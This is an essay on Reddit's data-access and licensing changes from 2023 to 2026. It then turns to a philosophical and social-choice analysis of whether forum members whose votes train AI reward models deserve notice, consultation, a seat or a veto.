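On April 18, 2023, Reddit announced a paid tier for heavy users of its API. Steve Huffman, its co-founder and chief executive, gave AI training as a reason. Google and OpenAI had said they trained on Reddit data. Gordon (2023), in *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data*, quotes Huffman's objection to companies that crawled the site without returning any of the value "to our users". The new fees would go to Reddit rather than to its users. Huffman promised that access would stay free for researchers and people who built moderation tools.

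New API terms also barred developers from training models on users' posts without the express permission of the rights holders, usually the users who wrote the posts. Reddit did not apply this standard to its own later deals and relied on the User Agreement instead.

Pushshift was one of the first services affected. According to Archive Team, Reddit cut it off on May 1, and Pushshift's existing archive went offline a week later. Reddit later let approved moderators use Pushshift again, but not researchers. A copy of posts and comments from June 2005 to December 2022 still circulates as a torrent, which people download from one another's computers.

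The price caused most of the anger. Reddit wanted $0.24 per 1,000 requests from the heaviest users. Christian Selig, who developed a popular reading app called Apollo, said it made about 7 billion requests a month, which would cost

$$\frac{7{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \times \$0.24 \approx \$1.7 \text{ million a month},$$

or about $20 million a year.

Charging per request is a poor way to prevent AI training, because an AI developer needs to copy each comment only once, while people who read through an app load new pages all day. The API can return 100 items per request, so copying even today's 27 billion posts and comments would take only 270 million requests and cost about $65,000. The ban on training without permission was a much greater obstacle to AI developers, and Reddit could have imposed it without charging. Reddit also wanted to recover the millions of dollars a year that it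 said it spent on serving apps. After calls with Reddit's staff, one app developer reported another motive, "the opportunity costs of users not using the official app".

### The blackout

On June 12, moderators made nearly 9,000 subreddits private, so the public could no longer read them. Most planned to reopen after two days. Michigan Public's *Thousands of Reddit communities 'go dark' in protest of new developer fees* quotes a post in which the organisers called the charges "a step toward killing other ways of customizing Reddit". More than 4,000 subreddits were still closed that Friday, including r/music and r/videos, which each had tens of millions of subscribers.

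The protesters wanted Reddit to lower the charges so that popular apps could survive. Reddit had exempted moderation tools from the fees, but Cornell researcher Sarah Gilbert said in Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023) that many moderators relied on these apps and on data archives. She added that the official app didn't work for people with visual impairments, who needed other apps to use a screen reader.

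The blackout's main demands did not include a say in AI training. It is therefore good evidence that moderators cared about their tools, but little evidence of what members thought about developers training on their votes.

Huffman replied that Reddit was not yet profitable and could no longer subsidise companies that used its data on a large scale. He said about 90% of outside apps would still have free access. Moderation bots and some non-commercial accessibility apps were also exempt, though he had already promised free access for moderation tools in April. Reddit did not lower the price, and Apollo, Reddit is Fun and ReddPlanet announced they would shut down.

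Huffman also said that the closed subreddits were "not going to stay offline indefinitely", even if Reddit had to find new moderators for them, and the company moved to replace some. Moderators who kept their subreddits closed risked losing communities they had spent years building. Most reopened within weeks, some with joke rules. Members of r/pics, for example, voted to allow only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. A developer who trained on that summer's votes without knowing about the protest could mistake them for a strong, sudden preference for pictures of Oliver.

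In September 2024 Reddit made another blackout much harder. Moderators of a public subreddit now generally need the company's approval to make it private.

Stack Exchange's moderators, who were also on strike in June 2023, got the data dump back within days. Reddit's protest was far larger but won less. Stack Exchange only had to resume an upload, while Reddit would have had to give up revenue as it prepared to go public. Reddit could also replace the moderators of a closed subreddit with people who would reopen it.

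### The Google and OpenAI deals

Reddit announced a deal with Google on February 22, 2024, the day it published its plans for a stock-market listing. Press reports put the price at about $60 million a year. A similar deal with OpenAI followed in May. Both deals gave the buyer access to Reddit's Data API, which supplies new posts and comments as they appear.

The API also supplies each comment's score, so a licensee can build preference pairs the way Anthropic's researchers did in 2021. In its announcement, Google mentioned additional "signals" that would help it display and train on Reddit content, but did not say whether these included votes. Neither Google nor OpenAI has said that it trains reward models on the scores.

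OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, owned shares in Reddit, so when OpenAI announced its deal with Reddit, it said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the result. Neither company mentioned asking Reddit's users or moderators, and there is no public evidence that Reddit consulted any group representing them. In March 2024 Reddit disclosed that the US Federal Trade Commission was looking into its licensing of users' content for AI training.

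The main benefit Reddit claims for users is that licensees must remove their copies of deleted posts. In a policy published in May 2024, Reddit also barred partners from using public content to identify people or run background checks on them.

These are real protections, but the contracts are confidential, so users can't check whether a licensee complied with them. Users can't opt out of licensing while leaving their posts on the site, and Reddit hasn't described any way for them to withdraw their votes from a licensee's records.

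### The crawler block and the Internet Archive

A developer has little reason to pay for data it can copy for free. In June 2024, Reddit announced that it would change its robots.txt file to exclude most crawlers and keep blocking unknown bots. Soon Google was the only major search engine showing new Reddit posts. Reddit denied that its deal with Google was the reason, and said some other search engines would not make enforceable promises about using its content for AI.

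Reddit also said researchers and the Internet Archive would keep their access for non-commercial purposes. Less than 14 months later, in August 2025, Reddit said AI companies had been scraping its content from the Wayback Machine, the Archive's collection of saved web pages. It restricted the Archive to saving little more than Reddit's homepage. Reddit also complained that the Archive kept posts after users had deleted them.

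Both complaints are plausible. The operators of an open archive can't easily tell historians from scrapers, and saved copies keep deleted posts available. But the Archive was one of the few places outside the company where the public could see what a thread had looked like on a particular day.

### Falling out with Google

Reddit's first licensing contracts ran for two to three years from January 2024, so renewal became an issue in 2026. By then Google often answered questions on its search page, sometimes using Reddit posts, so people had less reason to visit Reddit. Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026), a Spanish report from July, describes a debate inside Reddit over whether the $60 million was still worth it. PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026) reports that a few days later Huffman publicly criticised Google's AI summaries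 and called Reddit "the antidote to an automated web".

Investors wanted more AI deals. Reddit's shares fell 21%, the worst drop in the company's history, after it announced no new ones in its second-quarter earnings report, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

The deals still bring in only a small share of Reddit's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Reddit earned $847 million from advertising and $48 million from everything else, including data licensing. If Google was still paying $60 million a year, its fee came to $15 million a quarter, or less than 2% of Reddit's revenue. Losing Google's search visitors would hurt Reddit more than losing the fee, which weakens any threat to cut Google off.

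### The closures of 2026

On August 5 Reddit published a plan for its moderation tools and for outside access. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) describes the main new tool, Rules Hub. Moderators write a rule in ordinary language, and a language model decides whether each post or comment follows it. Rules Hub and related tools would eventually take over enforcement from Automod, a program that follows instructions moderators write, such as lists of forbidden words. Outside apps would have to move to Reddit's Developer Platform, also called Devvit, which runs them on Reddit's systems. Reddit promised to work with moderators and developers, and to leave existing Automod enforcement alone until moderators had helped test the replacements.

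In August, Reddit told developers that it would "continue to support limited public API access" and that the changes for existing apps "honestly won't happen this year." Eight weeks later, on September 30, it announced an end date for public API access. The table lists the main steps, taken from *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 31, 2026 | Reddit stops accepting new requests for public API access |
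| November 13, 2026 | RSS feeds end |
| November 30, 2026 | Registration closes for payments to developers who move their apps |
| January 12, 2027 | Reddit starts to cut off apps that have not registered or responded to it |
| March 2027 | Public API access ends for all remaining apps and users |

The cut-offs for existing apps fall in 2027, so Reddit kept to the dates in its August timetable. But "limited" access had become no public access, with exemptions only for partners that have written agreements. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) confirms that current licensees are unaffected.

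RSS is a format for listing a website's newest items so that people can follow the site in a reading app without an account. Reddit said scrapers now used the feeds on a large scale. It offered moderators an alternative that sends alerts to the messaging services Discord or Slack. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* that Reddit told everyone else "there is no replacement". Reddit also planned to limit Old Reddit, the site's older, plainer design, to moderators and people who had used it in the previous six months.

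On October 29 Huffman announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in" site. In the third quarter, 76.8 million of its 130.3 million average daily visitors (59%) were not logged in, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*. Logged-out visitors will still be able to see the homepage and any content they reach through a search result or shared link. Reddit has not decided what else people can read without an account. It planned to begin testing the change outside the United States by the end of the year.

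Alongside the announcement, Huffman warned that daily visitors could drop by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if search traffic kept declining. Visits from search engines had fallen by an average of more than a million each week in October. Reddit's shares fell 18% that evening, as Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) reports.

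Reddit said in October that it would keep licensing content and use the agreements to set terms for how others collect and use it. Huffman added that control over access mattered because how other platforms display Reddit's content can affect Reddit. The future of the Google deal had been unclear after the July reports, and it was still unclear after these statements.

### Moderators' bots

Moderation tools can keep working after the public API ends, but only if they move to Devvit, Reddit's own developer platform. More than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move by the end of September. Many moderation bots are written in Python, while Devvit uses TypeScript, so volunteers have to rewrite programs they may have maintained for years. Reddit offers $1,000 for each eligible app that completes the move, from a $1 million fund that can cover 1,000 apps, or about one in fourteen of those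 registered.

Moderators objected quickly. The post addressed to them drew 751 comments within four days, according to Rijo. One moderator wrote that RSS was their only way of finding out about new posts in some communities. Others expected more bans because new communities, and those that had never used Automod, would no longer be able to use it to remove, filter or approve posts.

Rules Hub also matters for preference data because moderators' decisions shape comments' scores. When a moderator removes a comment, people stop seeing it and voting on it. If a language model makes more of those decisions, the votes that Reddit sells will reflect how the model applies a community's rules as well as the members' tastes. A good tool might follow the rules more consistently than tired volunteers do. But when Goyal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older model, it often rejected comments that subreddits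 had liked, so moderators have reason to check a sample of the new tool's removals.

Personalised feeds may have a similar effect, because a post's score would depend more on whom Reddit's software had shown it to. In late October Reddit introduced a "For You" feed that mixes posts from a member's own subreddits with recommendations. The company also wants more visitors to log in, partly so that it can tailor what they see.

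### Research, and checks on what models have learned

In 2023 Huffman promised researchers free access to Reddit's data. By March 2027 they will need an agreement with Reddit or an app on its platform. Reddit has some reason to vet them, since one university team ran a covert experiment on members of r/changemyview. But an honest researcher may want to study something that embarrasses the company, and will have to ask the company for the data.

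The closures also make it harder to check whether a model represents a community accurately. For example, to test whether a new chatbot has learned what members of r/legaladvice value, someone could collect a few thousand pairs of comments from the same threads, hide the scores, ask the chatbot which comment in each pair is better, and count how often it agrees with the vote. The comments should be newer than the chatbot's training data, because otherwise it could do well by having memorized the threads.

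Of the three closures of 2026, the end of RSS affects such a test least, because the feeds carried the text of new posts but not their scores. The end of the public API affects it most, because the API was the practical way to collect thousands of scores. A login requirement would also hamper software that reads scores from ordinary web pages, although a person with an account could still copy a few dozen threads by hand.

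Researchers can still use the old torrents to study history, such as what r/askscience voted for in 2016, but most models may have trained on the same threads, and the copies include posts that users have since deleted. Google and OpenAI have contracts for a continuing supply of Reddit data, so they could run the test on new votes at any time, and they would not have to publish the result.

### Does closing the site protect its users?

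Reddit's complaint about scraping is well founded. At an early stage of Reddit's case against SerpApi, a federal judge accepted that scraping may plausibly have deprived Reddit of licensing income and damaged users' trust. Open RSS's *Go easy on the feeds, Reddit* defends RSS but concedes that many reading apps check for new posts far more often than they need to, and that Reddit is not wrong to count some of them as abusive. Reddit says that most unauthorised scraping takes place on pages anyone can read without an account. Requiring a login would let the company trace heavy use to an account and close it.

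Critics doubt that scraping explains everything. The developer Jeff Johnson, quoted in *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026), points out that Reddit had already begun in June to limit how often people could load the feeds, and asks why it didn't tighten those limits. Stricter limits would have slowed scrapers and left the feeds usable for a person following a few subreddits, though a scraper can get around them by spreading its requests over many addresses.

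Huffman gave three reasons for the login plan: a better experience for users, more advertising revenue and protection from scrapers. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, finds only two of them believable. Heer also writes that Reddit isn't acting out of respect for users' contributions and won't compensate users for them. Statements by Wong and Huffman support the emphasis on advertising. Wong told Fischer that logged-in users are about five times as engaged as other visitors, and Huffman said the app and logged-in users bring in over 80% of revenue. Reddit would therefore have good reason to push people to log in even if nobody scraped the site. Scraping could also have influenced the decision. Huffman says he resisted the change for a long time because he believes in an open internet, and that scraping helped to change his mind.

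Reddit's best argument is about deletion, because users themselves want to be able to remove their posts. Someone who wrote about an addiction at 19 may badly want the post gone at 30. But this argument supports requiring everyone who copies posts to honour deletions, which Reddit could make a condition of access for a university or the Internet Archive. It doesn't justify Reddit also deciding which research goes ahead, or selling the same posts for AI training without offering an opt-out.

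Reddit's promises are also a weak safeguard. Stack Exchange has tried to restrict its data too, but its users' posts are under a public licence that lets volunteers keep sharing copies. People who share the old torrents of Reddit data have no such licence from the users who wrote the posts. After the blackout, some members moved to Lemmy, a network of independently run forums, but they couldn't take the old threads with them without asking everyone who had written in them.

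A subreddit would face the same difficulty even if all its members wanted to give their votes to a university project. Each member can ask Reddit for a copy of their data, including a list of their votes, and pass it to the researchers. But from March 2027, the researchers would still need Reddit's agreement to collect the comments in bulk and learn what the members had voted on.

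## Should people whose judgments train a model have a say in it?

Platforms decide who may train on contributors' votes, and developers decide how to use them. The law mostly allows this, but contributors may still have a moral claim to a say.

Suppose 100,000 people vote on a mathematics forum, and a developer uses their votes to train the reward model for a general assistant with 100 million users. The members favored answers that stated their assumptions and corrected mistakes bluntly, so the assistant does the same when someone asks about a diet or a quarrel with a sister. The members learn of this from a research paper. This case is invented, but the Qwen team did find that a model trained on votes about mathematics learned to judge general conversation.

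The members could argue that they should have a say because they supplied the assistant's standards, or because they cast their votes for a different purpose. Someone could also argue that an assistant with so many users has power over those users, and that people under such power should have a say, but this argument supports the users' claim more than the members'.

### What the members contributed

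The contribution argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- The assistant's standard of a better answer came from the members' votes.
- People who supply an essential part of a product have a claim over its use.
- So the members have a claim over the use of the assistant.

The first premise is partly true, because this reward model wouldn't exist without the votes. But the developer chose which votes to use, how to turn them into scores and what other data to add, so the voters and the developer both shaped the standard.

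The second premise is weaker, because a contribution usually earns credit or a share of the benefits, and seldom control. A teacher who taught an engineer what a sound proof looks like has no say over the engineer's bridges. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that new technology rests on knowledge that many people produce and maintain, so fairness requires its makers to share the gains widely. An obvious objection is that fishers, farmers and young children had no part in most breakthroughs. Forum voters can answer this objection better than most people, because the platform has a record of what each of them did. But if supplying part of a standard earns a say, so does writing the answers they voted on, or the textbooks that taught them what a good proof is.

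*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) attributes most of the value of AI models to the millions of people who built shared resources such as Wikipedia. It estimates that only a few billion dollars will return to them, mostly from Anthropic's settlement over pirated books. It also considers the reply that AI gives something back, including new mathematical results, much as a fertilizer company raises everyone's harvest. Members of a mathematics forum might value those results more than most people do. But that reply only addresses whether the exchange is fair, and people who receive a fair return may still want to be asked for their consent.

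A better argument for giving contributors some control is that they maintain a shared resource. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people who depend on a common resource, such as a fishery, can make their own rules for it. Unlike catching fish, copying votes doesn't use them up, but the supply of new votes ends if members stop voting. This gives the people who maintain a forum a good claim to help decide who may take its votes and on what terms, but a much weaker claim to a say in what an assistant trained on those votes tells someone about a diet.

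### What the members expected

The context argument doesn't depend on how much anyone contributed. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms for sharing it. A new use that breaks those norms is presumed wrong, even if the information was never secret.

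When forum members vote on an answer, they share their judgment with other readers and expect it to help sort the page. Training a model on those votes changes both the recipient and the terms. Nissenbaum's theory presumes that this is wrong even when vote totals are public, because publishing something to one audience for one purpose doesn't permit every other use. The presumption can be overcome if the new use serves the forum's own purposes well. An assistant that teaches mathematics might pass this test on a mathematics forum, but it's harder to see how one that gives advice about a sister would.

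Some creative communities already reason this way. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, one participant explained that fan artists condemn "tracing" (copying another artist's drawing without permission or credit) but allow drawing over a "base", which an artist has published for that purpose. Both involve copying, but artists who publish a base expect it. A drawing is more personal than an up-vote, though, and artists who refuse AI aren't typical of forum members.

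The most serious objection is that open licences exist to permit uses nobody foresaw. Stack Exchange contributors gave up the right to approve each use so that strangers could build databases, archives and research tools without asking. If surprising uses required new permission, the licence would serve little purpose, and the requirement would burden small projects more than companies with lawyers.

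*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a fully open collection can still violate a group's authority over it. It draws on Indigenous data sovereignty, a movement which holds that a people should collectively govern data about itself, even when no individual's privacy is at stake. But forum membership is voluntary, and Stack Exchange's members joined a site that advertised its openness, so the argument gives little support to members who wrote posts. Voters have a simpler argument, which is that the licence covers text and they wrote none.

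Forum members can also complain that someone changed the terms without them. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini 2024), a work of philosophy, compares two 2016 votes that excluded EU citizens living in Britain, the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. The US election arguably mattered more to their lives, yet their exclusion from the referendum seemed more unfair. Valentini says this is partly because Britain could easily have let them vote. They had also moved there on an understanding that Britain then changed unilaterally. An objector could answer that every EU member state had always been free to leave, just as a platform can point to a clause that lets it revise its terms. Forum members have a milder version of the residents' complaint, because few people arrange their lives around how a site uses their votes.

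The remedy is easy for future votes. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) recommends showing people the terms when they contribute, in their own vocabulary. On the forum, this could be a sentence next to the voting buttons. But once members expect training, a complaint based on broken expectations becomes much weaker, so a platform could defeat it by announcing whatever terms it liked. People who object to their votes being used for training at all would need another argument.

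It is harder to give people a say over votes they cast years ago. *Govern the Model* gives the example of TRANSFER, a creative archive whose members can withdraw their work from the collection but have no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model trained on it. A meaningful choice about old votes therefore has to come before training.

### Power over the assistant's users

Anyone who sets the standards of a widely used assistant influences what millions of people read, and perhaps what they can do. If such power has to be justified to the people subject to it, and the usual justification is that they had a say, then the assistant's users should have a say in its standards.

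This authority argument conflicts with the contribution argument. If all 100,000 members use the assistant and every user has an equal say, the members together have 0.1% of the say. Suppose they want blunt corrections and most other users want gentle ones. The contribution argument favours the members, while the authority argument lets the other users overrule them.

Political philosophers have long argued about who should take part in such a decision. One answer, the all-affected principle, is that everyone the decision affects should. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman law, that everyone must approve what touches everyone. Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that the principle is less modest than it sounds.

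Goodin argues that nobody can list the people a decision will affect before it is made. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates this with a choice between two options, where one would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only the people whose situation actually changes may vote, the electorate depends on the result. The sensible correction is to include both A and B, since either might be affected. But almost any decision could affect almost anyone, if only because the money spent on it could have gone elsewhere. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin accepts that, ideally, everyone in the world would therefore be entitled to vote on everything.

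Goodin adds that including too many people costs nothing. If people vote only on their interests, those with no interest at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. But random votes cancel only on average. Take Lagerspetz's example of 1,000 affected people and a million unaffected ones. The typical margin from a million coin tosses is about

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000 \text{ votes.}$$

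If people with nothing at stake vote at random, the 1,000 affected people will lose about 16% of the time even when they all agree. If they split 600 to 400, the side with 600 loses about 42% of the time. Lagerspetz himself objects that people with nothing at stake actually vote on prejudices, mistaken interests and opinions about how others should live. A worldwide vote on how the assistant should explain a proof could easily override the people who need the explanation.

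Lagerspetz also points out that a principle that includes everyone can't be used to draw a boundary when a global vote is impossible, although drawing one was the reason for having the principle. And if people get a say because their interests are at stake, it's unclear why everyone should get an equal say. Someone who relies on the assistant every day for work may have a better claim than someone who tried it once.

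Valentini doubts that being affected by a decision entitles people to a say in it. A rejected suitor is deeply affected by someone else's decision to marry, and job candidates by a hiring decision, but neither should get a vote. Often the decision-maker only needs to take the affected people's interests into account. By that standard, a developer could treat the assistant's users properly by studying what helps and harms them, without giving them a vote.

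The main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people whom an authority commands or coerces. Lagerspetz cites Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. An assistant doesn't make laws, so the principle applies only if the assistant can coerce people in some other way.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine whether it can. Their example is an assistant that refuses to buy meat because its developer thinks eating meat is wrong. They argue that anyone who wants to base a democratic say on coercion must establish four claims:

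- **A developer can coerce users through an assistant.** This fails if users can easily buy the meat themselves or switch to another assistant. A vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers.
- **The coercion would be unjustified.** People usually defend this claim by pointing out how uncertain everyone is about values, but then they need a reason to be certain that coercion is wrong.
- **A democratic procedure would justify it.** The procedure has rules of its own, such as equal votes, and someone has to justify those too. People who disagree deeply might also agree on too little to guide an assistant.
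- **Experts could not solve the problem without a vote.** They might, for example by weighing rival moral theories according to how plausible each one is, or by making sure that people can choose among assistants with different values.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that the best approach may combine expert judgment with public input and safeguards against monopoly. Their point about switching seems right to me, but it depends on more than the number of companies. If every large developer trained on the same Stack Exchange votes, a user who changed assistants would meet the same standards. In the mathematics case, though, coercion isn't a plausible complaint, because a user who dislikes blunt answers can ask for gentler ones.

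### What is the voter there to do?

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers use human judgments for quite different purposes and rarely say which one they intend. The arguments above do not distinguish between the purposes a vote can serve.

Sometimes the people who judge responses apply the developer's own views to cases it has no time to examine. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In other projects, the judges provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. A developer that uses judgments this way has reason to take them seriously even when it disagrees, because the judges may know something it doesn't.

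Coyne's remaining possibility is that judges have authority, meaning their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. A lone worker who compares responses has no such authority. Coyne thinks a group can acquire it, like a small legislature, if the group is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

The mathematics voters meet neither condition. They chose themselves, and the developer made them no commitments. Their votes are best understood as evidence, which is good on whether a proof works but much poorer on how to speak to someone who has quarrelled with a sister. Coyne recommends using different people for each kind of question. People who know the subject should judge factual accuracy, and people who know a community's standards should judge offensiveness. Politically contested questions need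 a representative group with real authority. The developer should mainly decide matters of style, because it owns the model and its reputation is at stake.

I find the separation persuasive, but the appeal to ownership works only if the developer was entitled to everything that went into the model, and contributors dispute that. Separation is also difficult in practice, because a vote for a correct but blunt proof rewards both the correctness and the bluntness.

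Coyne also warns that a developer might avoid responsibility for its standards by advertising that an independent community set them, while discarding the judgments it dislikes. A developer that filtered votes through an existing reward model, as the Qwen team tried, couldn't honestly describe the result as the forum's own judgment.

Other philosophers disagree about whether RLHF could ever settle whose values a model should have. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, RLHF gives no good grounds for thinking a model's answers are right and no political legitimacy for imposing them. Steingrüber and Baum reply that Schuster and Kilov mistake a technique for a theory. RLHF is a way to put judgments into a model, and a developer could take those judgments from philosophers,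 a public vote or a forum. They are right about the technique, but a developer still has to defend its choice of judges, and the fact that the votes were free doesn't justify that choice.

Gabriel (2020) suggests what a defence would look like in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that because people will go on disagreeing about which moral principles are true, the task is to find fair principles that they can endorse on reflection. In the later *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling criticise the common aim of making a model helpful, honest and harmless on similar grounds. They think this aim gives too little guidance when several people's interests are involved, and rests on the wrong kind of justification.

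### Who chooses the rule?

Even if everyone agreed that the members should decide, someone would have to choose a rule for combining their judgments. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice matters, using an example with 23 voters and three options. The options could be answers to a mathematics question: a short, elegant proof (A), a long step-by-step proof (B) and a hint that lets the asker finish alone (C).

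| Members | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Instant runoff eliminates the answer with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes to each voter's second choice. This eliminates the hint, and the elegant proof then beats the long one by 12 to 11.

A different rule, ranked pairs, compares the answers two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which forms a cycle. The rule breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A over B, so B, the long proof, wins.

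The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. The hint wins with 25 points, ahead of the long proof with 24 and the elegant one with 20, so the same opinions produce three different winners.

No voting rule removes the problem entirely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies three reasonable conditions. The rule must produce a consistent ranking whatever the voters think, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options based only on how voters compare those two.

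Standard reward-model training also contains a rule, although developers rarely describe it as one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Bradley-Terry formula behaves like the Borda count. Define an answer's Borda score as its average chance of being preferred to another answer $z$. When the formula fits the data as well as it can,

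$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\text{sigmoid}(r_y - r_z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for answer $y$. It rises with the reward $r_y$, so the answers' rewards must follow the same order as their Borda scores. In the example, the hint wins an average of 54% of its comparisons, the long proof 52% and the elegant proof 43%, so the hint gets the highest reward. This result assumes that the developer knows how the members compare every pair and that the model can assign any reward to each answer.

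If the developer first reduces each comparison to the majority's choice, as many do, the reward model instead ranks answers by how many majority votes they win. Each of the three answers wins one, so they tie.

Forum data introduces another rule, because members can up-vote as many answers as they like and the developer usually sees only the totals. The long proof wins with 9 votes if each of the 23 members up-votes only a favourite, but the hint wins with 19 if each up-votes two answers. The result therefore depends on how many answers each member up-votes, even when their preferences stay the same.

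Each rule also favours a certain kind of answer. The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, and critics think this rewards blandness. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model scoring answers by their features can even rank one answer above another that everyone prefers. The model has to use the same feature weights for every comparison, and the weights that best fit the other comparisons may put that pair in the wrong order.

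Records that link each person's judgments would allow a wider choice of rules for combining them. If each person makes only one comparison, a developer can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart under fairly mild conditions. Stack Exchange can link a member's votes, but outsiders can't do so from its data dump, so withholding the linked records limits which rules outsiders can use.

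Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether every vote should count equally. A mathematics forum might reasonably give specialists more weight on whether a proof is valid, but not on whether a beginner could follow it. Someone must have the authority to set these weights, and a vote on them would need its own rule for counting votes. Every democratic proposal has this regress, but that is no reason to leave the decision to the developer, whose choice of rule needs just as much defence.

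### Would a say for the members make things worse?

Forum voters are a small, self-selected group whose tastes suit one activity. If the mathematics forum's members controlled the assistant, it might keep correcting people who came for comfort, and the harm would fall on people who never visit the forum. Choosing a more typical group wouldn't fully solve this, because a model can reflect majority values and still burden minorities, as *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out.

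A developer can use people's judgments as evidence without letting them decide, as a court does with an expert witness. So it isn't quite fair for the members to argue that if they are too unrepresentative to govern the assistant, they must be too unrepresentative to train it. But a court asks an expert only about the expert's subject. A developer that uses votes on mathematics to shape advice about families is going beyond what the members know, whether or not it gives them a say. The fact that they are unrepresentative is therefore as good a reason to limit the use of their votes to mathematics as it is to limit their say.

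A second objection is that each member contributes too little to justify a say. In a dataset of millions of pairs, deleting one member's votes would have no noticeable effect. One vote rarely changes the result of an election either, but citizens have a right to vote because they have equal standing under a government, not because of how much they contribute. If a community member's claim rests on contribution, it is tiny on its own and becomes substantial only when all the members make it together.

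The remaining objection is that if voters share control, a developer could blame them when the assistant causes harm. People who spent a few minutes a week sorting answers should not be held responsible for that. Lambert and colleagues argue that the organisation that builds an application must answer for whose preferences it included and how it weighed them. This is a good reason to keep legal and moral responsibility with the developer, but not to ignore the voters. Companies routinely consult people without making them liable for the result, and an organisation that must account for its choices should want to know what the votes meant.

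### From notice to veto

People whose judgments train a model can have a say in it in at least four ways, each demanding more of the developer than the last. Much of the disagreement comes from treating a say as all or nothing.

| Form of say | What the developer must do | On the mathematics forum |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announce the use before training | Members learn which votes the developer wants and why, and can stop voting |
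| Consultation | Ask for views and give reasons for its decision | Members explain, for example, that they up-vote some answers for being funny |
| Seat | Share decisions with members' representatives | A member helps to choose which votes count and how |
| Veto | Obtain agreement first | Members can refuse the use of their votes |

Community members have a strong claim to be told that their judgments are being used to train a model. This follows from the context argument, and none of the objections above defeats it. Telling them also takes little effort. An open licence removes the need to ask their permission, but it is not a reason to keep the training secret.

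Their claim to be consulted is nearly as good, because they know what their votes meant and the developer doesn't. To consult them, the developer could state in plain language what the reward model seems to have learned, such as a preference for correcting mistakes before offering help. Members could then say whether they meant this and whether they would want it applied outside mathematics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowd workers. Written principles are also much easier to understand and debate than millions of votes.

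It makes sense to give the members a seat when the decision is about how to interpret their votes or how the assistant should answer mathematical questions. Students who use the assistant to learn should also have seats in those cases, because a bad explanation would harm them most. The members have no better claim than other users to a seat when the decision is about the assistant's behaviour in general.

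A veto over the assistant would let 100,000 people decide for 100 million, and none of the arguments supports that. A veto over the use of their votes is easier to defend, especially for votes they cast before anyone had thought of training on them. But the developer could then pay other mathematicians to compare answers, and if they also preferred blunt corrections, the assistant would end up much the same.

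## Can a community give or refuse consent as a group?

If the members of a mathematics forum had a veto over the use of their votes, each voter could decide separately, or the forum could decide once for everyone. Separate decisions work poorly for votes, but a joint decision needs a person or procedure with the authority to make it.

### What one withdrawal changes

Two unaccepted Stack Exchange answers with 7 and 3 up-votes would score 3 and 2 under the rule that Anthropic's researchers published in 2021, so the first would rank higher. If one or two of its seven voters withdraw, it still scores 3 because the rule rounds. A third withdrawal lowers its score to 2, and the developer then has to drop the pair because the answers tie. The second answer would rank higher only if six of the seven voters withdrew.

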